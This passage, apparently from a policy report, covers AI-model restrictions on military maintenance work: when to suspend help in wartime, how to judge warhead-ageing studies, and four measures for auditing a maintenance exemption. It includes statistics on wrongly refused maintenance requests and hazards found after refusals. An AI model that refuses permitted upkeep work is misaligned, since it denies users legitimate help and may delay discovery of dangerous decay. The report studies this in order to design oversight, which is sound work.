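Suspension can also come too late, because an attacker can use the model's help to stock up on parts before attacking. A request to plan for twice the usual flying hours might be a warning of an attack, but a country that expects to be invaded would make the same request.

In this case, the forecasts should stop once an offensive war begins, but work that prevents accidents on the ground should continue. This would disrupt an owner that had relied on the model, and negotiators should state that in the agreement before anyone signs it.

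### A model of warhead ageing

Suppose scientists ask an AI system to predict how the materials in an old warhead will have changed in twenty years, because they want to know whether it will still work. The restoration clause would allow this. The hazard-reduction clause would allow a study of whether the explosive is becoming unstable, but not a study of whether the plutonium will give the intended yield. Many studies will address both safety and performance. If the restriction doesn't mention upkeep, whether the work is allowed will depend on how the reader interprets "develop" and "produce".

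A reviewer checking whether scientists are also using the system to design a new warhead can learn more from what they change between runs than from their own description of the work, which won't settle the question. If they vary the age of the materials and keep the design fixed, they are studying an existing weapon, whereas varying the design at a fixed age probably means they are studying a different one. The distinction isn't perfect, because scientists also vary a design slightly to measure the uncertainty in their predictions, and an old part may have changed shape. But a year of runs that move steadily away from the approved configuration would be hard to explain as upkeep.

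The answer under the conditional clause is "depends" rather than "no" because the clause can support this kind of check. This report recommends permitting the study only under a separate nuclear agreement that names the warhead and keeps the trained system inside the laboratory, and only with a reviewer who knows enough physics to understand the runs. Very few people outside the weapons laboratories have that knowledge.

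### Four things to measure

No published scheme seems to measure whether such an exemption is working, so these four measures are suggestions. Each can mislead a developer who looks at it without the others.

The simplest measure is the share of weapons requests that users label as maintenance. A sudden rise suggests that people are labeling other work as maintenance, but the share should rise somewhat under any exemption, because users stop sending requests that they know the model will refuse. A reviewer therefore needs to read a random sample of the labeled requests and count the false labels. If a sample of 100 contains none, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, since at that rate about one such sample in twenty would contain no false labels. Where one false label might conceal work on a new guidance system, the reviewer should read more than 100 requests.

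The second is each weapon's total change from its baseline, which catches small changes that add up. The record should cover range, accuracy, explosive power and the kinds of target the weapon can attack, including changes that engineers made without AI. Otherwise an owner could use the model for half of an upgrade and leave the other half out of the record. Armed forces won't publish these figures, but a reviewer with security clearance could report whether a weapon has stayed within its baseline without revealing them.

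Developers should also count refusals that they later reverse. Suppose a model refuses 400 maintenance requests, users appeal 50 of the refusals, and reviewers reverse 30. The developer could report that 60 percent of appealed refusals were wrong, or that 7.5 percent of all refusals were, but neither figure is the model's true error rate, because most users never appealed. Reviewers should also check some of the other 350 refusals. If almost no refusals are reversed, the model may be making few mistakes, or depots may have stopped appealing.

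The hardest number to collect is how many hazards people report after a refusal. If the model declines to study a batch of shells and inspectors later find dangerous decay in it, the refusal may have delayed the discovery. To judge whether refusals have this effect, the developer needs to compare the hazard rate for refused jobs with the rate for permitted ones. If 6 of 200 refused jobs and 60 of 2,000 permitted ones later involve a hazard, the rate is 3 percent in both groups and the refusals have made no obvious difference. If the rate for refused jobs is 9 percent, the clause may be too strict, although those jobs may also have been more dangerous to begin with.

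A depot that wants a looser rule has reason to blame the model for hazards the depot would have missed anyway, while an army that dislikes publicity may prefer to report nothing. A conditional agreement can require them to report hazards to the outside reviewer. If the rule doesn't mention upkeep, or bans all help with it, the developer will probably learn of a hazard only if it causes an accident large enough to make the news.
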